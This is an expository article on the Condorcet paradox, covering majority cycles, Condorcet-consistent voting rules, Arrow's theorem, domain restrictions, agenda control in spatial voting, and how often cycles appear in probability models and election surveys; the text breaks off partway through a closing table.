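# The Condorcet Paradox: Majority Cycles and the Problem of Combining Preferences

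## The three-voter cycle, its discovery and rules for breaking it

The Condorcet paradox is a result about majority voting. With three or more options, a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by a majority, even though every member ranks the options in a consistent order. It takes its name from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and politician who published it in 1785, and it belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Three voters are enough to produce it:

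| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, and voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same other option.

A full list of the voters' rankings, like this table, is called a profile. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Each voter's preferences are transitive, but the majority's are not, because a different pair of voters makes up each of the three majorities. The resulting loop is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and this profile has none.

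If no two options tie, the lack of a Condorcet winner always means that there is a cycle. Every option then loses to at least one other, so we can start from any option and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the number of options is finite, this path must eventually return to an option it has already visited. With an even number of voters, a tie can leave a group with neither a Condorcet winner nor a cycle. A cycle can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner. Condorcet gave an example with four candidates in which A beats everyone else, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A is still the obvious choice despite the cycle among the other three.

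Estimates of how common cycles are depend on which cycles a study counts. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) sorts elections by whether they have a Condorcet winner, so it does not count a cycle among candidates if another candidate beats them all. With four or more options, a study that counts every cycle can find more of them in the same ballots.

### Llull, Borda and Condorcet

Voting by pairs is five centuries older than Condorcet's work. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan philosopher and missionary, described it in three texts, which *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) transcribes and translates. The earliest, probably from before 1283, describes how 16 people elect a prelate from among themselves. They go through all 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the two people leave the hall and the others vote under oath for the worthier of the two. The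 winner receives one point, or both do if the vote is tied. Whoever has the most points is elected, with a further vote and then a drawing of lots if the totals are equal.

The texts do not show that Llull also discovered the paradox, although he sometimes gets credit for it. In 1299 he replaced the full set of comparisons with a knockout, in which the loser of each vote drops out and the winner meets the next candidate. This cuts 120 votes to 15, but it also omits the comparisons that would reveal a cycle. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, take this step as a sign that he never noticed cycles. They infer this from his silence, but the inference is a good one, and Llull's theology makes it more plausible. He thought that the electors were finding out which candidate was worthiest in the eyes of God. Hägele and Pukelsheim point out that if there is one true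 order and at least half of the voters see it correctly in every comparison, the long procedure and the short one elect the same person. The three-elector cycle in their article is a modern illustration.

In France the subject came up again in the 1780s, at the Academy of Sciences, which elected its own members. Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and mathematician, objected to the ordinary practice of electing whoever has the most first places. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates his example of 21 voters, of whom 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first. A wins, although the other 13 voters all put A last. Borda's remedy, now called the Borda count, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, and adds up the points. C then wins with 26, ahead of B with 21 and A with 16. (Borda himself gave 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, which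 raises every total by 21 and changes nothing.)

Borda also showed that an option's score reflects the total votes it would receive across all its head-to-head contests. His method therefore uses the same pairwise information as Condorcet's, but it adds up the votes, while Condorcet's looks at who won each contest. Because Borda's method ranks options by numerical score, the ranking cannot contain a cycle.

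Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, arranged for the publication of Borda's paper. In his *Essai* of 1785, a 495-page work on probability and majority decisions, he agreed with Borda's criticism of the ordinary method but rejected his replacement. His counterexample has 81 voters: 30 rank the candidates ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but the Borda count elects B, with 109 points to A's 101. B would also finish ahead of A under any other scale that gives more points for a first place than a second, because B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 and 39, and each has 11 last places.

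Borda and Condorcet disagreed over whether the voters' opinion of C should affect the choice between A and B. B defeats C by 69 to 12, a larger margin than A's, which puts B first in Borda's count. Condorcet considered this an error, since a majority prefers A to B. But that majority is a single vote, and the case for B has some merit.

### The sixty voters of the *Essai*

Deciding by head-to-head majorities has a difficulty of its own, and Condorcet stated it openly. The 60-voter example that textbooks usually attribute to him is genuine; Barnett translates it from page lxj of the preface. Written out as rankings, it runs:

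| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. (Barnett's English translation has the 17 voters declare for "B is better than C" where the totals require C over A, evidently a slip.) A few pages earlier, Condorcet had used 60 voters with the same first choices, 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C, but different lower places, and there C beat both rivals comfortably, so one cannot tell from the first choices alone whether there is a clear winner or a cycle.

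The Borda count gives A 58 points, B 69 and C 53. It elects B and puts A second, although C beats A by ten votes.

Condorcet's rule for breaking a cycle came from his view of voters as fallible judges of a question with a right answer, namely which candidate would best serve the common good. On that view, the three majorities in a cycle are statements that cannot all be true, and the one with the least support is the most likely to be wrong. Among the 60 voters, that is "A is better than B", which won by 33 votes to 27. Dropping it leaves B over C and C over A, which gives the order B, C, A. Condorcet did not apply the rule to this example himself, but with three candidates it allows no other result.

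Condorcet's rule is less clear when there are four or more candidates. In the preface, as Barnett translates it, he accepts majorities from the largest down until they settle the result, but in the main text he deletes them from the smallest up until the contradiction disappears. He gave no example to show how the two procedures fit together, and the nineteenth-century historian of mathematics Isaac Todhunter complained that he had never met such obscurity in a mathematical work.

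That may have contributed to the long neglect that followed. Barnett quotes the political scientist Iain McLean's remark that the theory of voting was "discovered four times and lost three times". By this count, the first discovery was by Llull and the fifteenth-century cardinal Nicholas of Cusa, who proposed what is now called the Borda count. The second was by Borda and Condorcet, and the third was by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who took up the subject through elections at his Oxford college. Llull's work was lost the longest. *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2001) reports that the electoral literature before 1990 ignored him completely.

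The fourth discovery is usually credited to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values* contains his impossibility theorem. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, has a claim to share the credit. He found cycles in the 1940s while studying how committees vote, and his 1948 article "On the Rationale of Group Decision Making" gave a condition on preferences that rules them out. *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953) published Borda's paper in English, with a note listing Black's article and Arrow's book among the recent works to compare with it. Black then examined the work of Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson in detail in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), and the subject has not been forgotten since.

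### Four rules that elect a Condorcet winner

Later theorists turned Condorcet's sketch into exact procedures. The four below all elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, so they differ only when none does.

**Copeland's rule** ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests, so it always has the highest count. The rule is named after the American mathematician Arthur Copeland, but Llull's earliest procedure is essentially the same. Copeland's rule handles cycles poorly because it ignores margins of victory. In the example with 60 voters, A, B and C win one contest each, so the result is a three-way tie.

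**Kemeny's rule**, from the mathematician John Kemeny, picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The 60 voters each compare three pairs, making 180 votes in all. The order B, C, A wins because it agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of them. The order A, B, C comes next with 100, and the other four have between 76 and 94. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because if it were any lower, moving it to the top would increase the agreement.

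The economist H. Peyton Young argued in 1988 that this is what Condorcet had been trying to describe. Suppose there is a true order, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability $p$, greater than one half and independently of everything else. If a candidate order agrees with $k$ of the $N$ pairwise votes, the probability of seeing those votes, were that order the true one, is

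$$p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

This rises with $k$, so the order that Kemeny's rule picks is the one that makes the actual votes most probable. The argument holds only if there is a true order to find. If voters simply want different things, Kemeny's rule may still be a sensible compromise, but this argument no longer supports it.

**Ranked pairs**, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, considers the majorities from largest to smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a loop with those already locked in. For the 60 voters, it locks in B over C (a margin of 24 votes), then C over A (10), and discards A over B (6) because it would complete a loop. The order is again B, C, A. A Condorcet winner always finishes first because no majority prefers another candidate to it, so none of its victories can be part of a loop.

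**The Schulze method**, devised by Markus Schulze, uses chains of victories as well as direct results. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) defines the method by treating a chain as only as strong as its weakest link. One option defeats another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Among the 60 voters, A beats B directly with 33 votes, but B beats C with 42 and C beats A with 35. This gives B a chain to A of strength 35, so B defeats A. B also defeats C (42 against 33) and therefore wins, while C defeats A (35 against 33). A Condorcet winner always wins under this method because it has a chain to every rival and no chain leads back to it.

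So Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all give Condorcet's answer. With three options and no ties they must, because each amounts to dropping the weakest majority in the cycle. With four options they can give different answers, as two constructed sets of margins show.

| | Margins | Copeland | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | A over B 12, B over C 10, D over C 8, C over A 6, A over D 4, D over B 2 | A and D tie | A | A | D |
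| Set 2 | B over C 12, B over D 10, A over B 8, C over A 6, D over A 4, C over D 2 | B and C tie | B | A | A |

Forty-two voters can produce either set. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, A, B, they add 2 to A's margin over B and cancel out on every other pair of options. Similar pairs of voters can build up any other margin.

In set 1, ranked pairs discards C over A because it has already accepted A over B and B over C, and it then accepts A's narrow win over D. The Schulze method still uses C's win over A as a link between D and A. D reaches A through C with a strength of 6, while A can reach D only directly, with a strength of 4. The same margins show why Condorcet's instructions caused trouble. Deleting the smallest majorities one by one until the contradiction disappears removes D over B, A over D and C over A, which leaves both A and D unbeaten.

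In Set 2, Kemeny's rule gives a different result from the other two. It agrees with as many pairwise votes as possible, which is the same as overruling the smallest total margin. It therefore overrules A's win over B, which has a margin of 8. Ranked pairs keeps that win and overrules two smaller majorities, of 6 and 4, for a total of 10. *$p$-orderings* (2025) places both rules in one family, indexed by a number $p$, in which ranked pairs emerges when $p$ is large. Whether several small majorities should be able to outweigh a larger one is a question of values.

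In practice, the choice between these rules seems to matter little. Todd and Volić took 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner, 14 from Scotland and 2 from the United States, and applied ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Barring ties, the three rules always elected the same candidate. They did not test Kemeny's rule. The agreement is also partly to be expected, since the cycles they describe in detail involve three candidates, and with three candidates ranked pairs and the Schulze method cannot disagree if they measure majorities in the same way.

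The size of a majority can be measured in more than one way. In the 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, Todd and Volić report that Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Dropping the smallest margin would elect Arab, yet they list Worlobah as the winner under all three rules, possibly because they ranked the majorities by the number of votes on the winning side. That gives the same order as the margins when every voter ranks every candidate, but not always when some voters leave candidates off the ballot.

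None of these rules can break the three-voter cycle described at the start. All three majorities are 2 to 1, so there is no weakest one to drop, and A, B and C are in symmetric positions. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must therefore declare a tie or choose at random. Llull's earliest text also ends with the drawing of lots, and in the modern theory of maximal lotteries, the outcome of the vote is itself a lottery over the options.

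## What can be proved: Arrow's theorem, restricted preferences and agenda control

Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method always produce a ranking without a cycle, but their order for two candidates can depend on where voters place a third. For Condorcet's 60 voters, all three rules put B above A, although a majority prefers A to B. If every voter moves C to the bottom of the ballot and keeps A and B in the same order, A beats both rivals and all three rules put A above B. The Borda winner also changes from B to A, which now leads B by 93 points to 87.

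In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some such defect. Condorcet, Borda and their successors had studied the properties of particular voting rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow instead listed properties that a rule should have and asked which rules have them all.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn a profile into a collective ranking. In the form that is now standard, his conditions are:

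- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile. With three voters and three options there are 2,197 of them, if voters may rank options as equal.
- Transitivity: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
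- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, two or more, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting violates only transitivity. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) instead classifies the same failure as a violation of unrestricted domain, on the grounds that majority voting has no valid output for a cyclic profile. The difference is only in classification. The Borda count violates only independence, as the example of the 60 voters shows.

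With three voters, three options and no ties, one can check every rule, although there are more than $10^{168}$ ways to assign a collective ranking to each profile. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows that unanimity, independence and transitivity reduce these to eight. Together they force a rule to treat all pairs of options alike, so the remaining rules differ only in whether each voter wins or loses when the other two disagree with them. If nobody can win alone, the rule is majority voting, and Condorcet's profile produces a cycle. If exactly one voter can, that voter is a dictator.

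Under each of the other four rules, at least two voters can each win alone, say voters 2 and 3. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options zyx, voter 2 yzx and voter 3 zxy. Voter 3 alone secures x over y, voter 2 alone secures y over z, and all three agree on z over x. This is again a cycle, so only the three dictatorships remain.

### Condorcet's profile in the proof

For larger numbers of voters, a proof strategy that D'Antoni traces to Arrow's 1963 edition uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if its members' shared preference always prevails, for any pair of options. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. Take any decisive group with two or more members, split it into G1 and G2, and suppose that the voters rank three options like this:

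| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | x, y, z |
| G2 | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

This is Condorcet's three-voter profile, with blocs in place of single voters. G1 and G2 both prefer y to z, so the collective ranking must put y above z. If it also puts x above z, G1 has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers z to x. If it does not, x is no higher than z and is therefore below y. G2 has then prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers x to y.

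If G1 secured x over z here, then by independence it will do so in every profile where its members prefer x to z and everyone else prefers z to x, whatever they all think of other options. G1 can also secure x over any other option w. Suppose G1 ranks x above z and z above w, while everyone else ranks z above both x and w. The collective ranking puts x above z because of G1 and z above w because of unanimity, so it puts x above w, even if everyone outside G1 prefers w to x. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make G1 fully decisive. The same argument works for G2.

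Every decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Since the number of voters is finite, repeated splitting must end with a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove a stronger result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. If a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some profile makes it produce a cycle through every option. Such a cycle leaves no clear winner, unlike the smaller cycle in Condorcet's four-candidate example.

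The theorem proves only that each rule fails for some profile. It does not show how often such profiles occur, so it is weak support for the political scientist William Riker's claim in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

### Giving up a condition

The economist James Buchanan objected to transitivity in 1954. He argued that a group is not a person, so there is no reason to expect its preferences to be consistent. Arrow later defended the condition on the grounds that, without it, a choice can depend on the path that leads to it. If the voters in the three-voter cycle first choose between two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore picks the result.

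A milder proposal is to require transitivity of strict preferences only and let ties be intransitive. Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that meets the other conditions produces an oligarchy, a set of people who prevail whenever they agree and who can each veto any collective preference they oppose.

Independence is easier to doubt. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gave the example of the 2000 United States presidential election, where independence requires the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot and relevant in any ordinary sense. The best argument for independence concerns strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD. B wins the Borda count by 8 points to A's 7. If the first voter insincerely moves B to last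 place, B drops to 6 and A wins. Iain McLean concludes that dropping independence brings "gross manipulability". Even so, the rules that break cycles all drop it, and it is probably the least harmful condition to lose for a group that must choose something.

The main reply to Arrow is that rankings contain too little information. Suppose each voter grades every option, for example as good, acceptable or poor, and the options are ranked by median grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are reworded for grades. It always gives a ranking because grades have an order, and it satisfies independence because an option's median depends only on its own grades. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting system on this idea, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out grading.

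This way around Arrow's theorem requires grades to be comparable between voters. If one voter's "good" is another's "acceptable", the median mixes different standards. When voters' thresholds can differ freely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

Adding up numerical strengths of preference gives a result that depends on the scale used for each person. Suppose one person values x at 10 and y at 0, while another values x at 0 and y at 6. The totals favour x. If the second person's scale is doubled, y is worth 12 and the totals favour y, although neither person's preferences have changed. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even when the strength of each person's preferences is measured, unless those strengths can be compared between people. Arrow had left strengths out because he thought such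 comparisons made no sense.

### Preferences that rule out cycles

One can also keep majority voting and give up unrestricted domain. In 1948, Duncan Black proposed the condition that preferences be single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is, on either side, from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. From best to worst, Papa's ranking is hot, warm, cold; Mama's is cold, warm, hot; and Baby's is warm, hot, cold. Warm porridge beats each alternative by two votes to one.

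Black proved that with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is always a Condorcet winner. The median voter is the one whose favourite has as many voters' favourites to its left as to its right. The median voter prefers this option to any option on its right, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further left. Together they form a majority. The same argument applies to options on its left.

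The full majority ranking is also transitive. Preferences over any three options on the line are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two. This rules out cycles of three, and without ties any longer cycle would contain one. With an even number of voters, ties can break transitivity. If one voter ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A.

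Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the options cannot be arranged on a line so that all three of Condorcet's voters have single-peaked preferences. Whichever option is in the middle, one of the voters ranks it last.

Sen's value restriction, from 1966, is a broader condition. It holds if every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks best, one that no voter ranks worst, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because no voter ranks the option that lies between the other two last. In Condorcet's profile, A is best for voter 1, worst for voter 2 and middle for voter 3. B and C also appear in all three positions, so the profile violates the condition.

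Value restriction prevents majority cycles when voters have strict rankings, and the proof is short. Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so someone prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore has the ranking ABC. For the same reason, other voters must have the rankings BCA and CAB. Every cycle of three options therefore requires all three of Condorcet's rankings, a combination that value restriction excludes. The combination does not always cause a cycle, however. If 60% of voters share one ranking, majority voting will reproduce it whatever the others think.

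### Two dimensions

Many choices, such as a budget that sets several amounts at once, do not fit on a line. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, pointed out that the known conditions for avoiding cycles dealt with lists of separate options, whereas many economic choices are points in a space with several dimensions. In such a space, the conditions allow hardly any disagreement among voters.

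The economist Charles Plott had shown in 1967 what condition a point must meet to be unbeatable in such a space. According to the summary in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980), if at most one voter's ideal point is at the proposed winner, all the other voters must form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. One voter who wants slightly more of something can break this pairing.

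They also describe an exception in which two of five voters share an ideal point. That point can be unbeatable without any such symmetry, because defeating it takes the votes of all three other voters. But they found that an exact equilibrium requires a similar balance when voters are continuously distributed, so a larger electorate does not by itself make one likely.

When no point is unbeatable, majority cycles extend across the whole space. McKelvey (1976) proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* for voters who prefer whichever point is nearer to their ideal. A sequence of proposals leads from any point to any other, and each proposal beats the one before it by a majority. Norman Schofield and McKelvey soon extended the result to more general preferences. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting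 Models*, McKelvey (1979) showed that the sequence can end at a point that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Three voters are enough to show how this works. Suppose a proposal changes two budgets, and the voters' ideal points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which form an equilateral triangle. The table starts with a proposal at the triangle's centre and gives each voter's distance from the current proposal.

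| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | In favour of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 and 2 |
| (−0.24, 0.43) | 0.49 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 1 and 3 |
| (1.24, 1.28) | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 2 and 3 |

After three majority votes, every voter is further from their ideal than at the start. They would all vote to return to the starting point, which would complete a cycle of four points.

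The last two moves work the same way. Reflecting a proposal across the line through two voters' ideal points leaves its distance from each of those points unchanged. A proposal just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both, so the two voters vote for it, even if it is much worse for the third voter. Each such move can carry the proposal further out.

### What an agenda setter can do

A chair who knows everyone's preferences and decides what comes to a vote, and when, could in principle use such a sequence to reach any result. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, examine how much of this power a chair has in practice.

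Voters must be willing to act on tiny differences. In the example, voter 1 supports the second move for a gain of less than 0.01. They must also vote on each pair of proposals without looking ahead. Parliamentary procedure in the English-speaking world usually adds another obstacle by including the status quo in the last vote. The proposal that survives the earlier votes must then beat the status quo directly, and (1.24, 1.28) would lose to it by three votes to none.

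Even without these obstacles, moving outwards is much harder than moving inwards. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. In the example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with a radius of 0.29. From any starting point, a chair needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the yolk's centre. But a single vote can increase the distance from the centre by no more than twice the yolk's radius. The final proposal in the example is 1.24 from the centre, or about 4.3 radii, and Feld and colleagues note that with this triangle even a distance just under 4 radii takes at least three votes.

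Moving the outcome far from the centre also requires proposals that swing widely from one side to the other. If a rule or custom keeps each proposal fairly close to the last, the outward movement soon slows. Feld and colleagues calculate that, with a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6, one vote can add at most 0.58 to the distance from the centre when that distance is 10, and at most 0.2 when it is 30. They expect the yolk to be small, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are many voters. If so, a chair has much more power to steer the outcome in a committee of three than in a large assembly.

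McKelvey's theorem proves that these sequences of proposals exist, but it does not show that real bodies follow them. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) distinguish instability in a model from instability in the world. They report that laboratory committees in a 1978 experiment by Fiorina and Plott were free to cycle but did not appear to behave as the theorem might suggest. Fiorina and Shepsle conclude that where majority voting leaves the outcome open, other features of democratic institutions decide it, such as who may make proposals and the order of votes.

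## How often cycles occur: probability models and election data

Researchers estimate how often majority cycles happen either by calculating from a probability model of voters' rankings or by counting cycles in real rankings. The best-known model gives a cycle in about one case in eleven, while most counts from large electorates are below one in a hundred.

### Rankings drawn at random

The best-known model, impartial culture, draws each voter's ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set can be divided among the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

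For a large electorate, consider the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A. Each voter adds either +1 or −1 to each margin. Someone who prefers A to B has only a one-in-three chance of also preferring B to C, because just one of the three rankings with A above B also has B above C. Every two margins therefore have a correlation of −1/3. As the number of voters grows, the margins approach a normal distribution, for which the chance that all three are positive has a known formula. Doubling it to include the opposite cycle gives

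$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.088.$$

If the three pairwise margins were independent, the probability of a cycle would be 1/4. Cycles are about two thirds less likely than that because individual voters' preferences are consistent. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) traces the three-option formula to work by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. The limit for large electorates is a good approximation even for modest groups, since the probability is already 8.7% with 101 voters.

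A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 voters, the political scientist Samuel Merrill found no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, prove that for large electorates the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every option added and tends to zero. Small groups with many options are also unlikely to have one. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, uses the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. By her formula, if three friends each rank 100 rentals at random, the chance that one rental beats all the others is about 28%.

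### Why impartial culture is not a forecast

Under impartial culture, no candidate is more popular than any other, so chance alone decides every head-to-head contest. In a large electorate, even a slight difference in popularity changes this. If 51% of a population prefer A to B, a majority in a random group of 101 people will still prefer B about 42% of the time. With 10,001 people this falls to about 2%, and with 100,001 it practically never happens.

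The Mallows model includes differences of this kind. It starts from a reference ranking, and other rankings are less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to reach them. Caizergues and colleagues point out that the probability that the top option in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

Sauermann shows that impartial culture does not give an upper limit on the probability of a cycle, although some specialists have treated it as one. If voters draw only from ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal chances, three voters produce a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. In a large electorate a cycle is almost certain, because two thirds of the population supports each of its three majority preferences. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman proved in 2003 that with three options impartial culture does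 maximize the probability of a cycle, as long as the majority preferences of the underlying population are free of cycles.

A large electorate therefore removes only the cycles that arise by chance. If the population's preferences form a cycle, a larger electorate will reproduce it more reliably. We cannot learn from the models whether real populations have such cycles, though some models are more realistic than others.

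In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models with real ranked ballots and found that a spatial model fitted the ballots best. In their simulations of three-candidate elections, the share without an outright Condorcet winner was 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. These figures include ties, which matter most in the smallest groups.

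This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem about cycles in two or more dimensions, because McKelvey allowed every point in the space as a proposal, while an election has only a few candidates. If voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, the candidate closer to the centre wins each head-to-head contest, so the majority ranking follows distance from the centre and cannot contain a cycle. Real electorates are not perfectly symmetrical, so cycles can still occur among candidates at nearly equal distances from the centre.

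### A survey of 253 elections

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the broadest test on national electorates. It uses post-election surveys from 59 countries, covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated options last, and then compared every pair.

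None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One presidential election did, in Peru in 2011. Cycles among options ranked below a Condorcet winner were also rare. Of 8,099 sets of three options, only five formed a cycle.

To allow for sampling error, they drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents, with replacement. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no resample had a cycle. For the Peruvian presidential election, about 26% of resamples did. But when they reweighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, all the cycles disappeared, and the former president Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of resamples. For Croatia's 2007 election, however, reweighting raised the share of resamples with a cycle to 11.4%.

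They also added random noise to the ratings to break ties, and again found few cycles. In Iceland's 2003 election, where many respondents had rated parties equally, the share fell from about 11% to 2%. The table in Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material* (2025) lists a few elections with shares of 5% to 8% that the article doesn't mention. In one of these, Latvia in 2018, adding noise reduced the share from 7.8% to zero, so ties probably explain the higher figure.

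### Why narrow margins need not produce a cycle

The closest three-way contest in the study was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative-liberal VVD by 342 to 327 and the green party GroenLinks by 309 to 274, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. There would be a cycle if D66's lead of 15 over the VVD and the VVD's lead of 8 over GroenLinks both reversed, and either could easily reverse in a new sample.

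They seldom reverse together, though, because many of the same people are involved. Of the 368 respondents who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD, 268 also preferred D66 to the VVD, and only 50 preferred the VVD to D66. A sample with enough extra GroenLinks supporters to put that party ahead of the VVD will therefore usually also increase D66's lead over the VVD.

Barbaro and Kurella report a cycle in only one of the 10,000 Dutch resamples. This looks too low, since ordinary sampling variation in their published counts should produce a cycle roughly 2% or 3% of the time. The overlap between the three results still makes cycles much rarer, because results that varied independently would produce one about 13% of the time. The discrepancy does not affect the main finding, which comes from the original samples.

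They attribute the lack of cycles to people's preferences roughly following ideology. Cycles would be impossible if everyone's preferences were single-peaked, but in a large survey somebody holds almost every possible ranking. Cycles are still avoided if few people rank the middle option last. In the Dutch sample, 125 respondents ranked D66, the middle party, alone in last place, compared with 250 for GroenLinks and 268 for the VVD, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

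Across the elections, ratings fell as the ideological distance between respondent and party grew. Distance alone accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. However, in 83% of the elections, describing the ratings required two or three dimensions rather than a single left–right line.

Surveys are better at showing that cycles are rare than at identifying the winner. In the German sample for 2013, the Christian Democrats narrowly beat the Social Democrats, and the result reversed in about a quarter of resamples. None of the resamples had a cycle. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, found the same pattern in samples from German, French and American election surveys. The samples rarely had cycles, and a sample was always more likely to get the population's majority preferences wrong than to have a cycle.

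Some national elections may be exceptions. In their review of earlier work, Barbaro and Kurella identify probable cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. They could not test the American case with their own data because the surveys for most US presidential elections asked for ratings of only two candidates.

### Counting real ballots

Ranked ballots avoid the need to infer rankings from ratings. The 16 elections without a Condorcet winner discussed earlier came from Todd and Volić, who also report how many elections they searched. The table compares their data with the survey data.

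| Data | Elections or polls | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | about 1,700 respondents | 1 cycle and 2 ties |
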